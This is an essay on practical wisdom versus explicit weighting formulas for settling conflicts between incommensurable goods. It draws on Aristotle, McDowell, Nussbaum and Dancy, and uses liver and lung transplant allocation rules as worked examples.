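# Practical wisdom versus formula in settling conflicts between incommensurable goods

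## What it means for goods to conflict without a common measure

Incommensurable goods are goods with no common unit for trading amounts of one against amounts of another. Liberty, fairness and the saving of lives are plausible examples. A quarantine order may save lives by confining people who have done nothing wrong, but there is no agreed rate for how many days of confinement one life is worth. Governments, hospitals and private people still choose between such goods all the time, and moral philosophers disagree about what makes such a choice sound. Some trust the trained judgment of a person who looks closely at the case, others want an explicit procedure for weighing the goods, and a third group thinks some cases have no answer. The dispute now extends to engineering, because designers build automated systems that trade several goods against each other without a person deciding each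 case.

The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, traces it to a Greek term that Aristotle used for the Pythagorean discovery that the side and diagonal of a square have no common measure in the numbers the Pythagoreans recognised. The diagonal is still clearly longer than the side, so two lengths can be ranked even when they have no common measure.

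### Three claims about goods

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish the claims that goods are plural, that they lack a common unit, and that some options cannot be ranked.

Pluralists deny that friendship, knowledge and liberty are all valuable only because they contribute to one ultimate good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) calls a "supervalue". Monists, such as utilitarians who hold that only pleasure matters in the end, believe there is such a good. Pluralists such as Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams appeal to regret to support their view. A person who has chosen correctly can still reasonably regret the option she gave up, which would be odd if she had only chosen more of the same good over less. Monists have to explain that regret in some other way or deny that it is reasonable.

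Chang defines two items as incommensurable when no cardinal unit can represent the value of both. A cardinal unit, such as the gram or the dollar, lets people state how much more of something there is. An ordinal ranking gives only an order, such as best to worst. In her *Introduction* to an earlier volume on the topic, Chang remarks that one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units.

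The strongest claim is about ranking. It says that some pairs of options are incomparable, meaning that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Usage varies, and the philosopher Joseph Raz and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* call such pairs "incommensurable". Any such claim must also specify the respect in which the options can't be compared. Chang's example is chalk and cheese, which are easy to compare once the question is which tastes better.

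A momentous instance of one good can outrank a trivial instance of another even when the two goods have no common unit. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where nobody hesitates despite having no unit that covers both. Chang gives a milder example using justice and mercy, which plausibly share no unit. A policy of proportionate punishment still does more for a state's political legitimacy than a parking attendant's merciful decision not to write a ticket.

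The inference does work in the other direction, so incomparable options never share a unit. If they did, one would contain more of it or they would contain the same amount, and that would rank them.

Chang names several writers who reasoned that options cannot be compared without a single scale, so rational choice must rely on something else, such as practical wisdom. The lack of a scale is not enough to support that conclusion, because people constantly rank options without units. Anyone who thinks conflicts between goods call for a special kind of judgment needs a further reason. Pluralists also disagree about whether the plurality of goods ever prevents ranking, and James Griffin, himself a pluralist, denied that it must.

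### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use the small-improvement test to check whether two options are equally good when neither seems better than the other. Economists and decision theorists had the idea first and applied it to preferences. R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. In the 1980s Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to values.

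If two options are exactly equal in value, any improvement to one, however slight, must make it better than the other, just as adding a coin to either pan tips a balanced scale. The test is to improve one option slightly and compare the two again. If the improved option is still not better, the original two were not equal.

The standard illustration is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to care for his elderly mother. Suppose that neither option is better than the other, and that the student then learns he would be slightly more useful to the Free French than he had thought. If the two options had been equally good, this improvement should settle the matter in favour of joining. Most people find it hard to believe that it would, and the student would presumably go on agonising as before. The options were therefore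 not equally good, and since we assumed that neither was better, they are incomparable.

Philosophers who reject this conclusion usually attack the assumption. They may say that one course is better and the student does not know which. Wang answers that the choice would stay hard even with an accurate forecast of what each course would achieve. This rules out ignorance of the facts as the explanation, but someone could still be ignorant of how the two goods compare. John Broome and others suspect instead that the comparison is vague. It may be indeterminate which course is better, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Chang accepts that the two are not equal but thinks they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. The test challenges the view that persistent hesitation means a tie, but it does much less to establish what the hesitation consists in.

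### Rules for allocating donated livers

Sartre's student makes one choice, for himself, but public bodies face similar conflicts when they write rules. The rules for allocating livers from deceased donors are a well-documented case. If the rules let a liver travel far, it can go to the sickest patient wherever that patient lives, which reduces differences between regions. But a longer journey costs more and keeps the organ without a blood supply for longer, which can damage it.

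In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, the companion site to a paper in *Transplantation*, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues describe how they simulated different rules for distributing livers. They replayed American registry data from 2010 and 2011 on waiting patients and arriving organs under each rule, and averaged the results of 20 runs. The rules fell into seven schemes. Some redrew the districts within which hospitals share organs, and some gave priority to patients within a circle around the donor's hospital.

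Another scheme removed boundaries. After the most urgent categories of patient, it ranked everyone in the country by a single score, equal to the patient's medical urgency minus λ times the distance to the donor's hospital. Urgency is a number that rises with the severity of the disease, and λ (lambda) is a constant that the designer chooses. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 600 miles away, and another has an urgency of 28 and is 100 miles away. With λ at 0.01, their scores are 29 and 27, so the sicker, more distant patient comes first. With λ at 0.02, the same patients score 23 and 26, so the liver goes to the closer one. With λ at zero, the score depends only on urgency.

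For each rule, Bertsimas and colleagues recorded several outcomes, including the number of deaths, the distance organs travelled, and how much the typical severity of illness at transplant varied between areas. This variation measures regional inequality. When it is large, patients in some areas have to become much sicker than patients elsewhere before they get a liver.

According to Wang, the study covered hundreds of settings across the seven schemes and plotted the results as trade-off curves. Some rules were dominated, meaning that another rule did at least as well on every count and better on at least one, so nobody has a reason to adopt them. The remaining rules formed a Pareto frontier, along which any gain on one count requires a loss on another. The researchers left the choice among these rules to the people who make transplant policy.

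Those people cannot assume the plotted numbers are accurate. Kasiske, Pyke and Snyder (2020), in *Continuous distribution as an organ allocation framework*, review how the registry's simulator fared when the United States began in 2013 to share livers more widely for very sick patients. It correctly forecast that transplant rates for those patients would rise but underestimated them, predicting 1,258 transplants for every 100 years that such patients together spent on the waiting list, when the actual figure was 1,478. They conclude that the simulator is reliable about the direction of change but not about absolute numbers. Even their claim about direction seems slightly too strong, since in the most urgent category the simulator forecast a rise in the death rate on the waiting list and the actual rate fell.

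Neither the study nor the simulator settled American policy. A rule based on circles around the donor's hospital took effect in February 2020, according to *Liver policy*, a web page from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplantation. Officials had also been developing a points system for livers, but HRSA directed the OPTN, the national transplant network, to pause that work, according to the minutes of a committee meeting (OPTN, 2025).

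A real policymaker is thus uncertain both about what a rule would do and about how much regional fairness is worth in lives. The three policies below are invented, and everyone concerned knows for certain what each would do, so only the conflict between goods remains. The access gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of waiting patients who receive a liver in the best-served region and the share in the worst-served one.

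| Invented policy | Deaths a year | Regional access gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 30 points |
| B | 1,050 | 10 points |
| A+ | 995 | 30 points |

Policy B narrows the gap by 20 points but leads to 50 more deaths a year than A. Suppose a conscientious member of the transplant committee studies the two and finds neither better. A colleague then points out that a small change in procedure would turn A into A+, which saves five more lives and leaves the gap as it was. A+ is better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B, and the member should now vote for it without further thought. But she may well still hesitate, because someone who could not decide whether 20 points of regional fairness justify 50 deaths is unlikely to find the answer obvious at 55. If her hesitation is correct, A and B are incomparable. Otherwise, either one of them was better all along, or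 they were equal and she has failed to notice that A+ is better than B.

### Judgment, formula and choice

The committee member lacks a weighting rule, which is an explicit procedure, fixed in advance, that turns amounts of several goods into a ranking of options. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, describes one such rule, the composite score that has ranked candidates for every deceased donor's lungs in the United States since March 2023. The score multiplies each of several attributes by a weight and adds the results. The attributes include how long the patient would probably live with a transplant, how long without one, and how far away the donor's hospital is. These are measured in different units, so the weights have to serve as exchange rates. The paper reports that the community mostly agreed on which attributes to include, but that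 the weights were a central point of debate.

A rule of the same type would compare A and B by treating each point of the access gap as equivalent to a fixed number of deaths. At exactly 2.5 deaths a point, A and B are equal and A+ is better than B. Below 2.5, A is better than B, and above it B is better than A. No fixed rate reproduces the committee member's pattern, in which neither A nor B is better, and neither A+ nor B is better. Her defenders and the rule's defenders disagree about whether this mismatch counts against the rule or against her.

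An objective function is the formula whose value an optimizing system is designed to maximize, or to minimize when lower values are better. Wang gives the example of a self-driving car's planning software, which scores each possible path by a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then picks the path with the best total.

Practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is the trained ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. A person who has it may not be able to write down in advance how she will decide.

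An AI controller is a hypothetical single AI system, or a set of copies acting as one, with the final say over a civilization's main trade-offs.

Many virtue ethicists and moral particularists hold that only practical wisdom applied to the case at hand can settle a conflict like the one between A and B. Virtue ethicists start from the character of a good person, while particularists deny that sound moral judgment depends on general principles. Their opponents hold that sound judgment either already follows a weighting rule, perhaps one that the judge cannot state, or would improve by following one. A third group holds that some pairs of options have no answer for wisdom or formula to find, and that someone must simply choose.

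The three camps disagree about whether optimizing an explicit objective function rules out judgment, whether existing AI systems show practical wisdom, and whether a single AI controller could exercise it on behalf of a whole civilization.

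## The virtue ethicists' case for judgment

Philosophers who prefer judgment to a weighting rule usually start from Aristotle's idea that a good decision depends on seeing the situation correctly, which people learn to do through experience and good character. In the 1970s and 1980s, David Wiggins, John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum turned Aristotle's scattered remarks into arguments against a common measure of value and against moral codes.

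### Limited precision and trained perception

Aristotle warns early in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that ethics allows only limited precision. Wealth and courage are good, yet both have ruined people, so general claims about such goods hold only for the most part. He thinks it is as foolish to demand proofs from an orator as to accept probable reasoning from a mathematician. Particular decisions allow even less precision. No set of precepts covers them, so people have to work out what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do.

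Aristotle observes that if ten pounds of food are too much for someone and two pounds too little, a trainer will not simply prescribe six, which would be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Similarly, anyone can get angry, but it is hard to be angry with the right person, to the right degree and at the right time. Reasoning cannot easily determine how far someone may stray from the right amount before she deserves blame, because that depends on particular facts and, Aristotle writes, "the decision rests with perception".

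Aristotle limits the role of case-by-case judgment by holding that adultery, theft and murder are always wrong. But he also remarks that the names of these acts already imply badness, so someone who accepts the prohibition on murder may still have to judge which killings are murders.

The perception Aristotle has in mind is like recognising that a figure is a triangle, rather than like eyesight or hearing. General knowledge is of little use without it. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, is less able to produce health than someone who knows only that chicken is good for people. Young people can be excellent mathematicians, but nobody expects practical wisdom of them, because they lack the experience that makes particulars familiar. Aristotle advises attending to the unproved opinions of experienced people as much as to proofs, because experience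 "has given them an eye".

Practical wisdom requires good character as well as experience. A clever person can find effective ways to reach any goal, good or bad. Aristotle reserves the term practical wisdom for people whose goals are good, because he thinks vice distorts a person's view of what is worth pursuing. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good, and that anyone who has practical wisdom has all the virtues. If he is right, the quality of a transplant committee's decisions depends heavily on the character of its members.

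### Working out what an end requires

Aristotle seems to rule out settling conflicts between goods through wisdom when he writes, "We deliberate not about ends but about means," and adds that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. If that were his whole view, a wise person could look for efficient ways to save lives or to make access fairer, but she could not deliberate about the two goals themselves.

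Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, reads the line differently. The Greek phrase translated as "means" is closer to "what is toward the end", and Wiggins distinguishes two senses of it. A drug is toward the end of relieving pain because it causes the pain to stop, while visiting a sick friend is toward the end of being a good friend because it is part of being one. People therefore also deliberate about what their ends consist of, and Wiggins counts discovering and specifying the end among the tasks of practical wisdom. A member of the transplant committee may be sure that she wants to treat patients fairly but still have to decide whether fairness here means giving each liver to the sickest patient or giving people in every region a similar chance.

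Wiggins calls the ability this takes "situational appreciation". *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979), which drew on an earlier printing of Wiggins's paper, describes how it works when several concerns compete. A woman misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends and her knowledge that this one needs comfort make the act intelligible, but they don't explain why that concern prevailed over her others. McDowell's explanation is that she saw her friend's trouble as the salient fact, the one that mattered most for what to do. A fixed ranking of concerns would also explain it, but he denies that anyone could lay one down in advance for every predicament.

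All this leaves open whether competing goods share a unit. In *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire* (1980), Wiggins notes that Aristotle called universal commensurability absurd and denied that knowledge and money have a common measure. Aristotle also wanted to treat every practical question as a question about which course is better for *eudaimonia*, a flourishing life. To do so, according to Wiggins, he need only claim that a person can discern which course is better from that point of view. This position is coherent, since people often rank things without units. But it assumes that there is an answer to discern, which anyone who thinks policies A and B are incomparable will deny.

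### Goods that no single scale covers

Nussbaum (1995), in the Spanish edition of her 1985 essay *The Discernment of Perception*, attacks the idea of a common measure itself. She describes a "science of measurement" that Plato hoped would free people from confusion when they choose. It combines three claims. The first, Metricity, is that in each choice all the options contain one value and differ only in how much of it they contain. The second, Singleness, is that this value is the same in every choice. The third is that actions matter only as ways of producing good consequences. Anyone who accepts all three will think that a rational person always maximizes one quantity, and the best-known candidate for that quantity is pleasure. Plato also expected the science to reduce weakness of will, because a temptation is weaker for someone who believes that it offers only a smaller amount of what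 the better option offers.

She finds in Aristotle reasons to reject every part of this. Pleasure is not one uniform thing, because nobody can identify the pleasure of an activity apart from the activity. People would also want to see, remember and know things even if doing so gave them no pleasure. In the *Politics* Aristotle considers a scheme that distributes political goods according to every respect in which one citizen surpasses another. Officials would have to compare one man's lead in height with another's lead in flute-playing, and Aristotle thinks such comparisons are impossible.

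Nussbaum's example is a choice between playing a musical instrument and helping a friend. If a single scale for comparing them measures what is distinctively good about music, it leaves out what is distinctively good about friendship, and vice versa. A scale that measures something else, such as efficiency, leaves out both.

A supporter of measurement could accept that people now treat these goods as different in kind, but still recommend that they learn not to, so that they can choose more rationally. Nussbaum answers that they would lose something real. She argues that valuing friendship for what it is means believing that a life without it would be seriously incomplete, however much of everything else that life contained.

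The argument is persuasive against the idea that music and friendship are two sources of the same good, but it is weaker against the use of weights. Officials who score lung transplant candidates on both survival and distance need not think that years and miles are the same thing. They only decide how much of one to give up for the other. The irreplaceability of friendship also doesn't rule out trading small amounts of it. A life with no friends may be incomplete however much music it contains, but it can still be reasonable to miss one evening with a friend for a concert. Choosing between policies A and B also means weighing amounts, in this case 50 deaths against 20 points of regional access.

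### Particular cases before rules

The essay also contends that judgments about particular cases take priority over rules. Nussbaum, as quoted by Hole in *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular*, argues that principles have authority only so far as they are correct, and are correct only so far as they contain no mistakes about particulars. She adds that a formula designed to cover many different cases cannot be highly correct. So when a rule conflicts with a careful perception of the case, people should doubt the rule.

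Hole thinks rules miss three things. First, some features of a situation are new, and nobody drafting a rule could have anticipated them. A doctor faces the same problem when a patient's symptoms match nothing in the textbook. Second, some features matter only in context. How much the wrestler Milo should eat depends on his training and on whether he has a match tomorrow. Moral particularists develop this point into a general theory of reasons. Third, people matter to one another as individuals. In Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*, Maggie Verver loves her father, and someone else with all his describable qualities could not replace him. This last point suits private life better than organ allocation, where most people would want officials to ignore their personal attachments.

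Nussbaum's view still allows for consistency. She distinguishes general rules, which apply to many cases because of some fairly abstract feature, from universal rules, which may be highly concrete. Someone can hold that anybody in exactly the same circumstances should act the same way, even though the description of those circumstances is too detailed to be of much use elsewhere.

Her premise that broad formulas are never very accurate is plausible for short rules, but the conclusion also depends on how accurate experienced people are. They make mistakes too, and a rule that is wrong in some cases could still be wrong less often than they are.

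### Kindness, rights and the unity of virtue

McDowell starts with the more basic question of what it is to have a virtue such as kindness. A kind person reliably does what a situation requires, and does it because she is aware that the situation requires it. A lioness who defends her cubs acts from instinct, so we call her brave only in a loose sense. McDowell concludes that kindness is a form of knowledge, a reliable sensitivity to what situations require.

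A kind person must be sensitive to more than people's feelings. Suppose an executor must decide whether to carry out a will that will upset one relative but gives another an inheritance they have a right to. If he responded only to feelings, he would withhold the money and act wrongly. McDowell assumes that a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct, so this executor would not be fully kind. He would also have to notice rights and recognise when to act on them. But sensitivity to rights belongs to fairness, so nobody can be fully kind without being fair. Because considerations of any two sorts can arise in the same situation, McDowell extends the argument to all the virtues. He concludes that what we call kindness, fairness and courage are aspects of one complex sensitivity.

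So on McDowell's view, a moral conflict is only between features of the situation, and full kindness and full fairness never require different acts. On a more familiar view, kindness and fairness can require different acts of the executor, and he needs something further to decide between them.

McDowell's argument depends heavily on the assumption that a virtue never leads anyone astray. In ordinary speech we call some people kind but unfair, and McDowell would have to say that they have something less than the virtue of kindness. His conclusion is also modest. He claims only that a virtuous person should be able to tell what the right answer is when there is one, and in a note he denies that there is always one right answer, or always a satisfactory way to act. A philosopher who considers policies A and B incomparable could therefore accept every step of his argument.

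### Codes and the number series

McDowell thinks that no reasonably adult moral outlook fits into a set of principles, a claim known as uncodifiability. However carefully someone drafts a code for her own moral views, she will meet cases in which applying it mechanically strikes her as wrong, even if she has not changed her mind, because the code never fully captured what she thought. McDowell therefore rejects a picture of moral reasoning that the idea of virtue as knowledge might lead one to expect, in which somebody could state what the virtuous person knows, and she would deduce what to do from a general principle about how to live and the facts of the case.

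For example, the designer of the score that ranks liver patients by urgency and distance might settle on a value of λ and then find that the score treats a distant patient badly for a reason nobody foresaw. She can add an exception, but McDowell would expect her to keep needing more, however long she worked at it.

A natural worry is that judgment without a formula is arbitrary. If no principle connects the designer's tenth exception to her first nine, it is unclear what makes it consistent with them. McDowell replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His answers up to 1000 fit this continuation as well as the correct one, so they did not show that the correct rule was in his head, producing them. The same is true of any pupil's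 answers, since they are finite in number and the series has no end.

McDowell agrees that we are right to be confident that pupils won't suddenly write 1004. But he argues that a formula in the head does nothing to support this confidence, because our only evidence for the formula is the behaviour we have already seen. The confidence rests instead on people's shared sense of what is similar to what. He thinks this shared sense also explains learning better. Children learn a moral concept from a few examples and some surrounding talk, then apply it to new cases. If a hidden formula guided them, they would first have had to guess it from those few examples.

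McDowell denies that an argument without proof must end in arbitrary choice. Two people may disagree over whether a hard case falls under some concept, and one of them may be reduced to saying "But don't you see?" His opponents hold that unless a formula could in principle settle the dispute, there is nothing to see, and the two must simply decide what to say. McDowell thinks these are not the only options, because even adding 2 depends on a shared sense of similarity, and nobody concludes that arithmetic is a matter of decision.

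The number series removes an objection to uncodified judgment, but it cannot show that moral judgment is uncodifiable, because "Add 2" is itself a formula. McDowell accepts that one can deduce the next number from it, and he concedes that mathematics has no hard cases of the kind he finds in ethics. The positive support for uncodifiability is our experience of repeatedly finding exceptions to moral codes. This is good evidence about the short codes that people write down, but weaker evidence about every possible rule, including rules too complicated for anyone to state.

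### Silenced considerations

McDowell thinks that when a virtuous woman goes into a burning house to rescue a child, the danger to herself does not count against the rescue at all. In other circumstances it would be a reason to stay away, but here the child's need silences it. If she instead weighed the danger against the child's life and found that the child's life weighed more, McDowell thinks it would be hard to understand Aristotle's distinction between virtue and mere self-control. The self-controlled person feels a pull towards safety and overcomes it. If a virtuous person also gave the danger some weight, we could picture her as feeling an equally strong pull, and nothing would distinguish her from the self-controlled person.

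A weighted sum cannot directly express the idea that danger doesn't count against a rescue but does count elsewhere. Suppose a rule scores each rescue at 10 points for every person saved, minus 1 point for every unit of risk to the rescuer. With one child and 4 units of risk, the total is 6. Staying outside scores zero, so under this rule the rescuer should go in, but the danger still subtracts 4 points. If the rule's designer values each life at 1,000 points instead, the total rises to 996, and the danger still subtracts 4. If she sets the weight on risk at zero, danger no longer counts in any situation, even when someone is considering entering a burning house to win a bet.

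The designer needs a weight on risk that is 0 when courage requires facing the danger and 1 when it does not. She can write such a formula, but it is no longer a sum with fixed weights. To apply it, someone must first determine whether courage requires facing the danger, which is the question the score was supposed to answer. She could instead list the situations in which risk doesn't count, but if McDowell is right that no code can capture what virtue requires, her list will never be complete.

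The contrast between silencing and weighing is not entirely sharp. McDowell adds in a note that whether virtue requires facing a risk depends partly on how grave the risk is compared with the importance of the goal. The woman must therefore be sensitive to both before any consideration is silenced. Silencing describes how the situation looks to her once she has seen what it requires, and something like weighing may have helped her see it. Following a rule with suitable weights might also lead to the same rescues, and the remaining difference would be in how she regards the danger.

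Silencing also seems to fit fear and temptation better than conflicts between two goods that both matter. If the transplant committee adopts policy B, the 50 additional deaths remain a serious objection to it even if B is right. The regret that pluralists appeal to is hard to explain if the losing consideration no longer counted. McDowell allows that a virtuous person sometimes has to make the best of a bad situation. But he explains salience in general as seeing one fact as a reason that silences all others, so it is unclear what she has left to regret.

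### How a wise person might handle a conflict

Psychologists and philosophers have tried to describe practical wisdom in enough detail to study and teach it. *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Key to Moral Decision-Making*, by Vaccarezza, Croce and Kristjánsson, compares two models, one from the Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues in Birmingham and the other from the Aretai Centre on Virtues in Genoa.

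In the Jubilee model, practical wisdom is a master virtue of the intellect that coordinates the moral virtues. An example from Hole illustrates its four functions. A woman's spouse asks whether dinner was good, and it was disgusting. She first has to notice what matters morally, for instance that her spouse is sensitive to criticism about cooking. She also has to keep her feelings in line with what is at stake. She needs a general idea of a good life to aim at, including the kind of marriage she wants. Finally, she has to combine honesty and kindness in one response. She might sincerely praise a side dish, or conclude that a frank answer is kinder in the long run.

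The Aretai model treats virtue as a single general moral expertise, with intuitive, deliberative and emotional components, so it has no separate virtues to coordinate. "Honesty" and "kindness" are names for that expertise in different areas of life. This resembles McDowell's single sensitivity, though Vaccarezza and her co-authors trace the idea to Plato and to psychological research on experts.

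The models differ over motivation and teaching. In the Jubilee model, the woman's honesty and kindness each continue to motivate her, and wisdom also motivates her to find the best resolution. In this model, children acquire individual virtues by habit before they become wise. Supporters of the Aretai model would train the components of expertise from the start, but they have not yet worked out how.

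Christian Miller doubts that a single trait, practical wisdom, could perform such different functions, and he finds the list of functions arbitrary. He also asks what would be left for the other virtues to do. Supporters of the expertise model answer that psychologists already recognise expertise as a single thing with several components, and they accept that nothing is left of the separate virtues. Supporters of the Jubilee view usually reply that a decathlon is more than the ten sports it comprises.

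The expertise model faces further difficulties, which Vaccarezza and colleagues call potentially fatal. Experts are normally skilled in one domain, while wisdom covers the whole of life. An expert can choose not to use her skill, but we would hesitate to call someone wise who knew what to do and didn't do it. And a skilled person need not have worthwhile goals. Vaccarezza and colleagues write that research on how experts adapt to unfamiliar problems may provide answers.

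Both models credibly explain how people get out of many conflicts. The woman at dinner may well find a reply that is both honest and kind. The member of the transplant committee has no such option, because she can choose only policy A, B or A+. In the Jubilee model she would integrate lives and fairness through "checks and balances", but Vaccarezza and her co-authors do not explain how she would know that she had struck the right balance. Their comparison is conceptual and includes no evidence on whether people with more practical wisdom resolve such conflicts better.

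### Whether "perception" explains anything

Critics suspect that appealing to perception only names the problem. Aristotle anticipated a version of this complaint when he admitted that the advice to act as the right rule dictates is true but unhelpful, like telling a patient to take whatever medicines the medical art prescribes.

Hole poses a dilemma for Nussbaum. If a wise person perceives what matters without inference, nothing explains why her perception counts as knowledge. If Milo sees that he should eat the white meat and another wrestler in the same position sees that he should eat the doughnut, neither has grounds for correcting the other. It is also hard to see how anyone could teach morality, since we teach a child who takes a neighbour's flower that stealing is wrong, not just that taking that flower was wrong. If perception does involve inference, the temperate man has learned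 what kinds of food are suitable and applies the lesson so quickly that he seems simply to see the answer. He is then relying on principles, and particulars no longer come first. Hole recommends this second option to Nussbaum, although he thinks it makes her claim about the priority of particulars trivial.

McDowell's reply to the first half of the dilemma is that people who see a case differently can do more than repeat themselves. One can redescribe the case so that the other notices what she had missed, or remind her of the point of the concept in dispute. Such arguments do not compel agreement as a proof does, but they are appeals to reason. He also thinks moral reality is very difficult to see clearly and that selfish fantasy distorts our view of it, so a person who relies on perception should not be too confident. As for the second half, he can accept that people learn from general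 statements, but his account of teaching implies that the statements are approximate and that pupils must know how to go on from them.

There is also a scholarly reply that critics understand perception too narrowly. *Perception in Aristotle's ethics* (Rabinoff, 2018) interprets Aristotle's concept of perception broadly enough for people to perceive the ethical significance of particular things. Aristotle's example of the triangle suggests something similar, since a person needs the concept of a triangle to recognise one but does not usually work through a definition.

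These replies make moral perception less mysterious and show that it is open to criticism. But they don't provide a way to tell whose perception is correct when two experienced and decent people have exchanged all their descriptions and still disagree. Members of a transplant committee could easily disagree this way over A and B. With a weighting rule, they could at least see where they differ, since each could name the number of deaths she would accept to narrow the gap by one point.

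### The need for a general conception of the good

Even for Aristotle, practical wisdom requires more than attention to particulars. He describes the wise person as someone who deliberates well about the good life in general, and he says that wisdom must "also recognize the particulars", which implies that it deals with universals too. Defenders of formulas can argue that if a wise person consults a general conception of the good, that conception might contain the ranking of goods that she supposedly does without.

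McDowell accepts that she has such a conception but denies that anyone could write it down definitively. It shows in which facts she finds salient, and others come to understand it by learning to see situations as she does. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, gives the general end a larger role. He argues against Wiggins that the virtues share a highest end, so conflicts between them are not radically incommensurable. But he denies that a highest end amounts to a universal rule, because circumstances still affect whether and how a person can achieve it, so she still needs situational appreciation.

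In *Wisdom and Perspective*, Tiberius (2005) gives a different reason for wanting both. Tiberius argues that people learn the worth of some goods only by being absorbed in them, and that nobody can be absorbed in everything at once. For example, in Ann Patchett's novel *Bel Canto*, rebels hold a vice president hostage in his own house for months before he steps into the garden and notices for the first time how beautiful it is. A good parent, similarly, does not stop to consider why parenthood is valuable. A wise person must therefore move between perspectives. She also needs to step back at times and form a conception of a good life, or her commitments may undermine one another and she will have little reason for confidence in any of them.

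*Practical Wisdom*, a paper on conflicts between reasons, comes closer to a rule. It starts from the view that reasons of different types are incommensurable and that some radical conflicts between them have no answer. Even so, it says practical wisdom includes an "Override Principle" for judging when a reason of one type overrides one of another type.

A general conception of the good need not be a formula, so the objection does not refute the case for judgment. But the more someone relies on that conception to settle a conflict, the more reasonable it is to ask what it contains. If the committee member said that her idea of a good health service favoured B, her colleagues could fairly ask whether it would still favour B at 60 additional deaths, or at 100.

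## The particularists' case that reasons change with context

The British philosopher W. D. Ross believed in general duties but denied that any rule determines which of them prevails when they conflict. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) asks whether right acts share a general character that makes them right. Utilitarians answer that right acts all produce the most good, while Ross lists several kinds of duty. According to *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, a set of university lecture notes, some come from a person's own past acts, such as the duties to keep promises and make up for wrongs. Others, such as gratitude, come from what other people have done. Ross also recognised duties to be just, to do good and to avoid causing harm.

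Ross called duties such as keeping promises and helping others prima facie duties, because each can give way to another. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for lunch and on the way sees someone injured in a car accident. The promise still counts in favour of going to lunch, but the injured person's need matters more. Afterwards he owes his friend an apology or another lunch. Ross can therefore explain why people reasonably regret what they gave up. This is harder for McDowell, who thinks the losing consideration no longer counts as a reason.

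Väyrynen (2018), in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, distinguishes contributory principles from overall ones. A contributory principle states that some feature always counts for or against an act. An overall principle states what a person ought to do once everything relevant has been taken into account. Ross accepts contributory principles but thinks duties combine into a verdict in ways too complex and context-sensitive for any overall principle to capture. He could say that saving lives and treating regions fairly both always count, but that the transplant committee must still judge which matters more in choosing between policies A and B.

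### Holism about reasons

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejects contributory principles as well. His main argument starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a feature which favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another or even count against it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a dinner guest who thinks of a funny remark. If the other guests would enjoy it, its being funny is a reason to make it, and a stronger reason than usual if the mood has become too gloomy. If the remark would also be offensive, a holist may think that its being funny no longer counts in its favour at all. During a eulogy, its being funny would count against making it, because the funnier the remark is, the more it would disrupt the funeral.

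Dancy calls the guests' willingness to laugh an enabler because it allows the humour to be a reason without itself being a reason to say anything. He calls the offence a defeater and the gloom an intensifier. He also identifies attenuators, which weaken a reason without removing it.

Dancy thinks reasons for belief work the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, he points out that an object's looking red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if someone knows she has taken a drug that swaps how red and blue look to her, the same appearance is a reason to believe that the object is blue. It gives her no reason, not even an outweighed one, to believe that the object is red. He finds it strange to suppose that moral reasons follow a different logic from all other reasons.

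Critics such as Brad Hooker doubt that moral examples show the same thing. Perhaps the humour of the offensive remark still counts slightly in its favour, but the offence outweighs it. Väyrynen thinks that examples alone cannot settle this, since people's judgments about which description fits may be unreliable. Roger Crisp concedes that features such as lying vary in how they count, but thinks that virtues and vices do not. He could say that a lie told in a game of bluff is not dishonest, and that dishonesty always counts against an act. Dancy answers that virtues vary too. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that does not make the act any better.

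Joseph Raz and others object that holists describe reasons incompletely. On their view, the guest's full reason for speaking is that the remark is funny, harmless and welcome, and that combination always counts in favour of speaking. Garrett Cullity, in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), observes that the two sides can agree about when a person has a reason and still disagree about what the reason is. That disagreement matters to a theory of reasons, but it would rarely change what anyone should do.

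Holism does matter in practice if a rule leaves out the context on which a reason depends. Väyrynen suggests that inequality may be bad only when it results from unfairness or fails to benefit everyone. Suppose patients in every region, even the worst-served, are less likely to die under policy A than under policy B. The 30-point gap in access might then be no objection to A. The same gap would be a serious objection if A saved lives in one region at the expense of another. A rule that equates each point of the gap with a fixed number of deaths gives the gap the same weight in both cases. It also leaves out intensifiers and attenuators, which may be more common in public policy than complete reversals.

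### How much particularism the claim about conflicts needs

In *Principled Ethics*, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge draw distinctions that yield up to 120 possible versions of particularism, by Schroeder's count in *A Matter of Principle* (2007). Four of these versions bear on conflicts between goods.

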